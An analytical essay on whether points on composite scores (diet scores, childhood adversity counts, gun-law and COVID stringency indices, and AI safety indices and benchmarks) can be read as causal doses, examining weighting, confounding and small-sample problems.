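| Habit | Mortality ratio (95% interval) | Association lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate alcohol | 0.81 (0.71–0.93) | 23.5% |
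| Little meat | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) | 16.6% |
| Vegetables | 0.90 (0.78–1.05) | 16.2% |
| High fat ratio (olive oil) | 0.91 (0.79–1.04) | 10.6% |
| Fruit and nuts | 0.93 (0.82–1.06) | 11.2% |
| Little dairy | 0.94 (0.81–1.07) | 4.5% |
| Legumes | 0.94 (0.83–1.08) | 9.7% |
| Cereals | 0.99 (0.86–1.13) | 6.1% |
| Fish | 1.08 (0.95–1.22) | Not calculated |

If a point were a dose, all nine ratios would be the same. They look different, but the intervals are wide. A rough test that treats the nine estimates as independent gives a chi-squared of 10.9 on 8 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.2. Differences this large could easily arise by chance even if every habit lowered mortality by 7 percent. So the study doesn't establish either that the score is a dose or that alcohol matters more than legumes.

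Trichopoulou and colleagues give other reasons to be careful with the breakdown. People probably remember what they drink better than what they eat, and random errors in reporting food would make its effects look smaller. "Cereals" covers both wholegrain and refined products, and "dairy" both low-fat and full-fat ones, so each of these components also combines different versions. The median man in the study ate only 24 grams of fish a day, which makes a benefit hard to detect.

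The components may also affect each other. *Definitions and potential health benefits of the Mediterranean diet* points out that olive oil encourages people to eat more vegetables and legumes, and that the analysis couldn't capture this. A regression that holds vegetable intake fixed estimates only the effect olive oil has through other routes.

The total has problems too. The medians usually come from the sample, so the same amount of vegetables can earn a point in one country but not in another. A Greek woman needed about 500 grams a day to earn that point. High scorers also differ from low scorers in more than diet. Among the 450,111 Europeans in *Adherence to the Mediterranean Diet and Obesity-Linked Cancer Risk in EPIC* (2025), those with 7 to 9 points had more education and were more likely never to have smoked. Researchers can adjust for such differences only as well as they can measure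 them.

### Adverse childhood experiences

The best-known score for childhood adversity counts how many kinds a person went through. For *Relationship of Childhood Abuse and Household Dysfunction to Many of the Leading Causes of Death in Adults*, Felitti, Anda and colleagues (1998) surveyed 9,508 members of a Californian health plan. They asked about seven categories: psychological abuse, physical abuse, sexual abuse, violence against the mother, and living with someone who abused drugs or alcohol, was mentally ill or suicidal, or had been in prison. Each category counted once, however often or severely it occurred.

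Health risks rose with the number of categories of adversity people reported. Compared with people who reported none, those who reported four or more had 4 to 12 times the risk of alcoholism, drug abuse, depression and attempted suicide, but only 1.4 to 1.6 times the risk of severe obesity and physical inactivity. Many later researchers have called this pattern a dose-response relationship.

Dube, Anda and colleagues (2001) studied both the count and its components in a larger sample of 17,337 adults from the same project. Among people with no adversity, 1.1 percent had attempted suicide, compared with 35.2 percent of people with seven or more kinds, an adjusted odds ratio of 31. Taken separately, each kind multiplied the risk by two to five. Spread evenly over seven points, an odds ratio of 31 is only about 1.6 per point. The separate estimates are probably larger because children who suffer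 one kind of adversity often suffer others, so each estimate includes some of the harm from the others.

Particular combinations of adversities also seem to matter. Putnam, Harris and Putnam (2013), in *Synergistic Childhood Adversities and Complex Adult Psychopathology*, studied eight adversities in a national American survey. Some pairs were associated with more psychiatric illness than expected from each adversity separately. The patterns differed by sex, with sexual abuse more important for women and economic hardship for men.

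The components' relative importance can also depend on the outcome. The psychologists Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan distinguish threat, such as violence, from deprivation, such as neglect, and argue that the two affect development differently. Lambert, King and colleagues (2017) found some support for this among adolescents. Exposure to violence was associated with difficulty regulating emotion, and poverty with weaker cognitive control. As with incidents and data leaks, no single set of weights would suit both outcomes.

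Most of these component studies, like the count, rely on adults' memories. Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues (2019) compared such memories with records made during childhood and found that, on average, about half of the people with recorded maltreatment did not report it as adults. If illness affects what people remember or disclose, both the count and its components could be misleadingly associated with illness. Families in which children suffer several adversities also differ from other families in income, genes and neighbourhood, and no analysis can adjust for all of these differences.

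In *Inside the Adverse Childhood Experience Score* (2020), Anda himself, with Porter and Brown, later called the score a crude measure that doesn't account for how intense or frequent the experiences were. They objected to using it to make decisions about individual patients.

### Firearm laws in 50 states

The same argument has been more heated over gun laws, partly because legislators can act on the answer. *Firearm Legislation and Firearm-Related Fatalities in the United States* (Fleegler, Lee and colleagues, 2013) gave each state one point for each of 28 possible laws it had in force. Between 2007 and 2010, scores ranged from 0 in Utah to 24 in Massachusetts, and 121,084 people died in firearm suicides and homicides.

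The researchers sorted the states into four groups by score. After adjustment for poverty, education, race and other factors, the states with 9 to 24 laws had 0.58 times the death rate of the states with 0 to 2 laws (interval 0.37 to 0.92). The median number of laws was 16 in the first group and 2 in the second, so if every law did the same amount, each would lower the death rate by about 4 percent. The two middle groups didn't differ clearly from the group with the fewest laws.

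The association disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for gun ownership, with a ratio of 1.00. This adjustment removes the effect the study is looking for if laws save lives by reducing ownership, but it removes confounding if strict laws pass more easily in states with few guns. Fleegler and colleagues say their results fit either explanation. The adjustment also partly holds the outcome fixed, because the study measures ownership by the share of suicides that involve a gun, and gun suicides account for 61 percent of the deaths studied.

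Points from different categories of law had different associations with deaths. One more point for background checks was associated with a ratio of 0.84, and one more for restrictions on assault weapons with 0.73. For laws against trafficking, which supply 9 of the 28 points, the ratio was 1.01. In a later review, *Firearm Laws and Firearm Homicides* (2016), Lee, Fleegler and colleagues found the strongest evidence for background checks and purchase permits and called the effects of many other types of law uncertain. Other researchers continued to use gun-law scores as doses. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one such result as a 4 percent fall in children's firearm mortality "for every 10-point increase in a gun control score".

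Kalesan, Mobily and colleagues (2016), in *Firearm legislation and firearm mortality in the USA*, tried to estimate each of 25 laws separately instead of using a total score. Nine laws were associated with lower firearm mortality in 2010, nine with higher mortality, and seven with no clear difference. The study projected that a national requirement for firearm identification, which helps police match bullets to guns, could cut the death rate from 10.35 to 1.81 per 100,000.

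Their reply to critics, *Comment on comments about "Firearm legislation and firearm mortality in the USA"* (2016), lists the estimates before and after adjustment. These are some of the mortality ratios:

| Law | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm identification | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Background checks for ammunition | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Universal background checks | 0.72 | 0.39 |
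| Theft reporting by owners | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Theft reporting by dealers | 0.68 | 1.64 |
| Assault weapon ban | 0.57 | 1.70 |
| Firearm locks | 0.64 | 3.90 |

Before adjustment, all 24 restrictive laws have ratios between 0.50 and 0.79. After adjustment, one law appears to cut deaths by 84 percent and another appears to almost quadruple them. The assault weapon ban is associated with more deaths in this analysis, while points for assault weapon laws were associated with fewer in the study by Fleegler and colleagues.

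Gelman (2016), in *Why this gun control study might be too good to be true*, objected that a regression with 25 predictors and 50 data points can support only a vague suggestion. With the other variables included, the model estimated about 30 coefficients from 50 states. David Hemenway, who had worked on the 2013 study of the total score, told a journalist that the effects were too big to believe.

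The estimate for firearm identification shows why. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in *Have We Found Gun Laws That Could Reduce U.S. Gun Deaths* that only Maryland, New York and California had such laws, and that their gun death rates in 2014 were 9.0, 4.2 and 7.4. If the laws multiplied deaths by 0.16, the rates without them would have been about 56, 26 and 46. The highest rate in any state between 2007 and 2010 was about 18, in Louisiana.

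Kalesan and colleagues reply that critics accuse them of using both too many variables and too few. Adding poverty, urbanisation and the Black share of the population to their model barely changed the results, but these checks use the same 50 states, so they can't show that new data would give similar answers. Kalesan and colleagues also treat the unadjusted results, in which every restrictive law is associated with fewer deaths, as a sign of robustness. But states that have one such law tend to have many, so this pattern would appear even if only one of the laws worked, or if none did and the states differed for other reasons.

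The gun-policy researcher Daniel Webster says states weren't enforcing the identification laws in any meaningful way at the time, an objection that also applies to the count. Kalesan and colleagues answer that passing a law can change what the police do before anyone enforces it, and they note that Fleegler's score also ignored enforcement. Wien, Mora and Kramer (2025), in *Unequal enforcement, unequal inference*, make the general point that most policy studies assume a single version of each law, although enforcement differs between places and groups.

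More years of data help produce plausible estimates. In panel data on the states from 1991 to 2016, universal background checks reduced homicides by an estimated 15 percent, which is much easier to believe than a 61 percent reduction in all firearm deaths.

### COVID-19 restrictions

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker recorded what governments did each day of the pandemic. Its stringency index is the average of nine items, each scaled from 0 to 100: school closures, workplace closures, public transport closures, cancelled events, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home orders, restrictions on internal movement, international travel controls, and public information campaigns. For most items, a measure that covers only part of the country scores half a step lower on the item's scale.

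Closing every school in a country therefore adds 100/9, or 11.1, points, and so does a coordinated national information campaign. A government could reopen its schools, launch a campaign and keep the same score. The tracker's creators said that the index records how strict a government's policies are and shouldn't be read as a rating of how well they work.

*Government Responses and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) used data from 186 countries up to March 2021. It found that a score ten points higher on the strictness index was associated with about 6 percent fewer daily deaths later. A full school closure or a full information campaign adds slightly more than ten points to the index.

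Liu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) examined the tracker's items separately in 130 countries and territories during the first half of 2020. School closures and restrictions on internal movement were strongly associated with lower transmission, as were limits on gatherings, but only at their strictest level. The evidence was inconclusive for stay-at-home orders, information campaigns, transport closures and international travel controls, which are four of the nine items. *Inferring the Effectiveness of Government Interventions Against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) used different data from 41 countries. It found large effects for closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing high-contact businesses, and a comparatively small additional effect for stay-at-home orders.

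Estimating each measure's effect separately is also difficult, because many governments introduced several measures within a few days of each other. Brauner and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at nearly the same time.

Both kinds of analysis must also account for governments that tightened restrictions because deaths were rising, and for people who stayed at home without being told to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60 percent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. A study that attributes the whole change in behaviour to policy will overestimate the effects of both the index and its individual items.

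### Policies adopted together

Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, measured how common this problem is in 13 databases covering 502 social policies, on subjects from tobacco to family leave. For 65 percent of the policies, the other policies in the same database explained more than 90 percent of the policy's variation across places and times.

To see what this does to precision, they ran a simulation. They

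1. invented an outcome that the policy of interest didn't affect
2. estimated the policy's effect while adjusting for all the other policies, the place and the date
3. shuffled each policy at random across places and times, so that policies no longer came together, and estimated the effect again

The variance of the estimate was typically 57 times as large with the real pattern of adoption as with the shuffled one. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it was about 7.5 times as large. A study that could measure an effect to within 2 percentage points with the shuffled pattern could measure it only to within 15 with the real one.

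The figure varies widely. Variance rose by only 7 percent for child tax rebates, but the estimates for some family leave policies were practically useless. The figure may be too high for outcomes that only a few policies in a database affect, because researchers wouldn't need to adjust for the rest. It may be too low when policies from other databases also affect the outcome. For example, both unemployment benefits and gun laws affect suicide.

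Leaving the other policies out avoids the loss of precision but introduces bias. If governments usually adopt an effective policy and a useless one together, the useless one will seem to work. Adjusting for both can also cause bias when few places have one without the other, because the estimate then depends on a few unusual places or on extrapolation to combinations nobody has tried.

Matthay and colleagues suggest looking for outcomes that only one of the policies affects, or for finer measures, such as the size of a benefit. They recommend studying policies as a set when governments adopt them that way. In one of their examples, a study sorted states into four groups by the strictness of their alcohol policies and found that the groups differed in how much people drank.

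A follow-up paper, *Causal Inference Challenges and New Directions for Epidemiologic Research* (Matthay and Glymour, 2022), adds that researchers may be able to estimate the effect of overall stringency when they can't isolate any single policy. But it warns that studies often treat a one-unit rise in a policy score "as having the same effect regardless which policy was added". The two claims are compatible because a score can describe a policy environment even when its points aren't interchangeable.

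A count would work better than this warning suggests if every state adopted the same laws in the same order. Each score would then correspond to exactly one set of laws, and a one-point rise would always mean adding the next law. No step would be incongruent, although the steps could still have different effects. The strong correlations that make separate estimates so imprecise would also make the total unambiguous. But a legislature still couldn't use the count to estimate the effect of passing the fifth law without the first four.

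There is also little research on whether policies change each other's effects. For tobacco, *Strengthening tobacco control research* (2024) describes the evidence as very limited and mixed.

### More people or more states

All four scores weight their items equally, and their totals have a fairly regular relationship with harm. The estimates for individual components are scattered, but for different reasons. Greek adults eat vegetables and drink wine in many combinations, so a large enough survey would separate their effects. The adversity studies already have thousands of participants and large differences in risk. Their main problems are recall errors and confounding.

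The number of states limits studies of gun laws. Surveying more people in each state wouldn't add new combinations of laws, so researchers have to wait for states to change their laws. The pandemic studies had more policy variation because governments lifted and reimposed restrictions at different times, but the virus and people's fear of it were changing too.

### Where totals do better

The Greek study shows how much precision a total score can add. The mortality ratio for one point on the diet score is 0.93, with an interval from 0.90 to 0.97. The interval for vegetables alone is wider, from 0.78 to 1.05. The study would have needed roughly 11 to 16 times as many deaths to estimate each food's effect as precisely as the effect of one point.

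Trichopoulou and colleagues offer two explanations for why diet scores give more consistent results than single foods. Chance is less likely to distort several components in the same direction than to distort one. A study that uses a score also compares people who do well on most components with people who do badly on most, while a study of vegetables compares people whose diets are otherwise about average. If each component has a small benefit, the total score can show a difference that none of the nine components would show alone.

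The choice of weights can also make little difference to results based on total scores. Fleegler and colleagues repeated their analysis with a scoring system from the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, that gives more points to laws the group considers important, and the results were essentially the same. Other gun-law scales also correlate highly with one another, and which one researchers use has little effect on the findings of gun-violence studies. States that do well under one set of weights also do well under the others, so rankings change little, but the data can't show which weights are right.

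A score can predict outcomes even if its weights aren't causal effects. A health service can estimate how many deaths to expect among people with low diet scores without knowing whether meat or alcohol is responsible, provided they keep eating and drinking much as they do now. The prediction can fail if a campaign persuades them to raise their scores by eating more cereals.

A score that predicts well for groups may predict poorly for individuals. *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health From Results of Adverse Childhood Experiences Screening* (Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of adversity counts in two cohorts, one British and one from New Zealand. People with higher counts had worse health on average, but the count correctly identified which of two people would have a later health problem only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin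 toss.

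## What a point means on current AI safety indices

In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they cover. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the company's overall score.

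| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
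| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

An A counts as 4, a B as 3 and so on. Improving by one full grade in any one domain, such as from D to C, adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to the overall score. Even a rise from F to A+ would add only 0.72, so a company can't gain a whole point by improving in a single domain.

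The averaging rule applies only across domains. Within a domain there are no fixed weights, so each expert decides how much a bug bounty counts compared with outside testing. If the experts weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1/60. Monitoring models during internal use, which is in the first domain, would then count two and a half times as much as endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, which is in the second.

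The scorecard also gives domain grades only as letters and appears to round them down, so an F could be anything under 0.7. The values of Meta's six letters average 1.05, well below its published score of 1.32.

### Higher scores with lower grades

Meta scores 0.44 higher overall than Z.ai, even though it is a full grade lower on current harms, because it has better grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Alibaba Cloud scores 0.22 higher overall than xAI because it has higher grades for current harms and governance, though its grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are lower.

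The nine companies form 36 pairs. Six of these are incongruent, meaning that the company with the higher overall score has a lower letter grade in at least one domain. The other four of the six are Meta and Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and xAI, and xAI and DeepSeek, and the companies in each pair are less than a point apart. At least one more pair is incongruent in a way the letters don't show. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute names OpenAI as the leader in that domain.

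Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is also too small to mean much. If five experts graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's overall score 0.01 by changing a D to a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

OpenAI has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so Meta could match OpenAI's grades without getting worse in any domain. But Meta would have to improve in all six at once, and the domain grades don't show which indicators would have to change.

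### Practices, pledges and past incidents

Many of the indicators aren't mitigations. Some record practices, such as testing by outsiders before release. Others record disclosures, such as publishing a model's system prompt, or pledges, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Four are results on safety benchmarks, one covers past incidents and how the company responded, and another records whether the company completed the institute's own survey.

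A company can therefore raise its score in ways that have very different effects on harm. The Future of Life Institute recommends improvements that it says companies could make "with relatively modest effort". They include giving a named body the authority to stop a release, which could prevent a disaster, and publishing a whistleblowing policy, which may change little if the policy already exists.

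Because the score includes past incidents, regressing incidents on it is partly circular. Suppose two companies have the same mitigations, but one has ten more incidents a year because it has more users. If the experts give that company a full grade lower for current harms, its overall score is 0.17 lower. Comparing the two companies would suggest that a one-point rise prevents 60 incidents a year.

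The experts marked companies down for incidents. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images, including of minors, and Meta over child safety. Because incidents have no separate grade, removing them from the score would mean dropping the whole current harms domain. If the letter grades are rounded down, the average of the other five domains would be 0.66–0.72 for Z.ai, 0.64–0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.64–0.78 for xAI. These ranges overlap, so the three companies could not be ranked, although xAI's overall score is more than 0.2 below the other two.

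Researchers could also count only incidents that happened after June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Then no incident would affect both the score and the outcome. But a company with many past incidents would probably have more in the future regardless of its mitigations, so the score could predict incidents even if nothing it measures prevents them.

### Other obstacles to a causal reading

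What companies disclose may differ from what they do. The institute relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies say, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Four of the nine companies didn't return its survey.

A point also measures different things in different editions. Since the Winter 2025 edition, the institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain, and Robert Trager has joined the expert panel. Over the same period, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. Its fall could reflect worse conduct, the new indicators, the missing survey or a combination of these.

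Deployment scale is a confounder. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in the top three, and OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with their chatbots. They have far more users than most companies on the list, so a simple comparison with Mistral could make high scores appear to cause harm. Capability is another confounder, because more capable models can do more damage and may also lead their developers to adopt more safeguards.

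A regression on nine companies can't separate the effects of 37 indicators. Even a regression on the six domain grades would have to estimate seven numbers, including the intercept. Adding controls for scale and capability would bring the total to nine, so the model would fit the data perfectly whether or not its estimates were right.

### What the index is for

The index may still do what the institute intends, which is to give specialists and the public a comparable picture of how responsibly companies develop AI, and to track it over time. The institute doesn't claim to estimate how many incidents a point prevents. It also grades companies against absolute standards, so adding a company doesn't automatically change the others' scores, whereas with min-max scaling it can.

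The institute acknowledges that its indicators may miss safety culture and that letting experts choose their own weights makes grading less consistent. One of its experts pointed out that the "current harms" domain doesn't fully represent current harms. Some harms, such as the erosion of people's independent thinking, are hard to measure or attribute to one company.

The index has also drawn outside criticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which let businesses add their own controls. This is a reasonable point about bundles, since mitigations that the developer didn't install may protect a user, but businesses can also remove safeguards from an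 open model.

The index may influence the companies it scores. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already affecting internal discussions. If so, publishing a low score could reduce harm, but the reduction would come from publicity, not from the mitigations the score counts.

### SaferAI's ratings of written commitments

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, and its aggregation rule is much more explicit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) score twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. They weight the criteria by their own judgement of importance, calculate a score for each of four dimensions, and give the dimensions equal weight.

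SaferAI has since updated its ratings, but the December 2025 figures show clearly what a point can contain. Three pairs of companies were exactly one point apart in the published scores:

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
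| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Naver | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 |

All three pairs are incongruent. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is (−6 − 7 + 3 + 14)/4 = 1 point. Meta leads Google DeepMind overall but scores 7 points lower on risk treatment, the dimension that covers safeguards and information security. Companies with equal overall scores can differ just as much. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16 overall, but xAI scores 5 on risk treatment and NVIDIA scores 14.

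In SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI's framework scored 12 points higher than Meta's overall, but Meta had the highest risk modelling score of any company, at 41 percent, while OpenAI scored at most 29 percent. The Future of Life Institute bases its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators, so a higher score in that domain can hide a lower score on part of it.

Stelling and colleagues score the text of each company's safety framework, not what the company does. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it, so a company can gain points by editing a sentence. The promise might change behaviour, especially in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But companies don't always keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its evaluation results.

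The choice of what to score can also change the gap between two companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which covers a broader range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

A company that adopted the best practice from any framework on each criterion would score 51, compared with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are correlated with lower risk. That correlation alone wouldn't show that closing the gap would make AI safer, because it could be due to confounding.

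### Points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the simplest rule, giving a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

Equal weights are easy to understand in an index of transparency, where disclosing how much water a training run used earns the same point as disclosing how well the model's mitigations work. But the two disclosures are very different for a regulator interested in incidents, and neither is itself a mitigation.

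Anthropic discloses almost everything OpenAI does and more, so moving from OpenAI's disclosures to Anthropic's would mostly add items. It would remove only two, a policy on retaining and deleting data and a bug bounty. Losing the bug bounty matters because paying outsiders to find flaws is more likely to prevent incidents than many of the other disclosures.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two editions used different indicators and covered different companies. Part of the fall still came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting how much computing power it used for training.

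The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, but in 2024 companies could submit their own reports. On average, they released new information on 16.6 indicators. A company could gain many points by describing what it was already doing. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher in 2025.

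### Averages of benchmark scores

Benchmark composites measure models directly. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five tests. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and AnthropicRedTeam uses prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. BBQ tests for social bias. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, to detect models that refuse too often.

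The overall score is a plain average of the five. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected these results in November 2025:

| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
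| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

HarmBench accounts for about 81 percent of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. Stanford's AIMS Lab classes *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team* as saturated, meaning models score so well that the tests barely distinguish them. Although the formula gives all five tests the same weight, a gain of 0.01 on the average usually means a gain of about 0.05 on HarmBench, so the composition of a point is fairly predictable.

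HELM Safety measures how a model behaves after a company has made a change, such as retraining the model or adding a filter. Its score could therefore serve as a rough outcome in an experiment on mitigations, but not as the treatment, provided that test behaviour is a good guide to behaviour in use.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems relative to a reference system. A system gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. If the reference gives 100 violating responses, a system that goes from 151 to 149 rises from "Fair" to "Good", while one that goes from 149 to 51 stays at "Good". If a new reference system gave only 60, a system with 95 would drop from "Good" to "Fair" even though its own responses hadn't changed.

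### What safety benchmarks have in common

In 2024, much of the concern about these benchmarks was that they measured general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated capability scores for several dozen language models and compared them with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences. Developers could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

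*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so part of a rise in a model's HELM Safety score could come from better reasoning.

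In one analysis, two benchmarks with the same scoring format were more likely to agree than two benchmarks for the same concept. A company might therefore improve on several safety tests at once because its model has become better at one style of answer.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a single safety ability behind eight benchmarks, using up to 192 models. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77 percent and correspond roughly to strict refusal, truthfulness, and handling requests whose harmfulness depends on context.

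Strict refusal has opposite effects on different benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If a model became stricter and gained 10 points on HarmBench but lost 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average would stay the same. Similarly, a change in the components of total cholesterol can matter even if the total doesn't change.

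A composite can be valid even when its components are only weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not occur together. But the weaker the correlations, the less a reader can infer about any one component from the average.

### Scores and later incidents

The causal reading would be more credible if higher scores at least predicted fewer incidents. Neither the indices nor the benchmark studies above compare scores with later incidents.

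In the closest recent study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and compared the results with other measures of behaviour. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the strongest correlation was 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97), between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and resistance to a separate set of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues stress that their outside measures are stand-ins for real-world harm.

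The study also shows how a high score can mislead. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main metric, higher than five of 21 models that could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models, but the score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying and failing.

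Correlations from small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge. This looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A study of nine companies could easily find an equally strong relationship between scores and incidents by chance.

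The AI Safety Index has had four editions, but pooling them wouldn't give four independent samples, because they cover many of the same companies. It would also combine scores from different sets of indicators.

### What an index would have to publish

For a point to be usable as a dose, an index would have to publish:

1. every company's result on every item, with the evidence and its date
2. the complete formula, and scores under both the old and new formulas whenever it changes
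3. whether each item records a practice, a disclosure, a pledge, a test result or an incident, and whether an outsider has checked it
4. the harm that the score is meant to reduce, measured separately and in relation to how much people use the product
5. an estimate of how much of that harm each item prevents, with its uncertainty and any interactions with other items
6. weights in proportion to those estimates

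SaferAI gives a score, quotations and reasons for every criterion. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but not the experts' individual grades, and it has no fixed formula for grading within domains.

The Cloud Security Alliance is removing "Reputation" from its RiskRubric score because that component mixed a vendor's track record with the behaviour of its model. It is also cutting the weight on security from 25 to 20 percent, so comparing scores from before and after the change would require recalculating the old ones.

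The fourth depends on companies, because calculating incidents per user requires knowing how many people use a product. Wan and colleagues found that usage and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A regulator could require this information, but it would also need a common definition of an incident. Otherwise, the companies that report most openly would look the most dangerous.

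The fifth is the hardest. Developers can run factorial tests of filters and classifiers, and a regulator could ask for the results. Nobody can test a whistleblowing policy in the same way, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate how many a safety framework prevents. An index could report such items separately, but its score would then cover much less than any of the company indices does now.

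Where proportional weights aren't possible, an index could define a package of changes without specifying the value of a point. SaferAI's best practices would be a natural choice, because anyone can look up which commitments take a framework from its current score to 51. Researchers would then be studying a specific change, though they would still have to find out how much harm it prevents.
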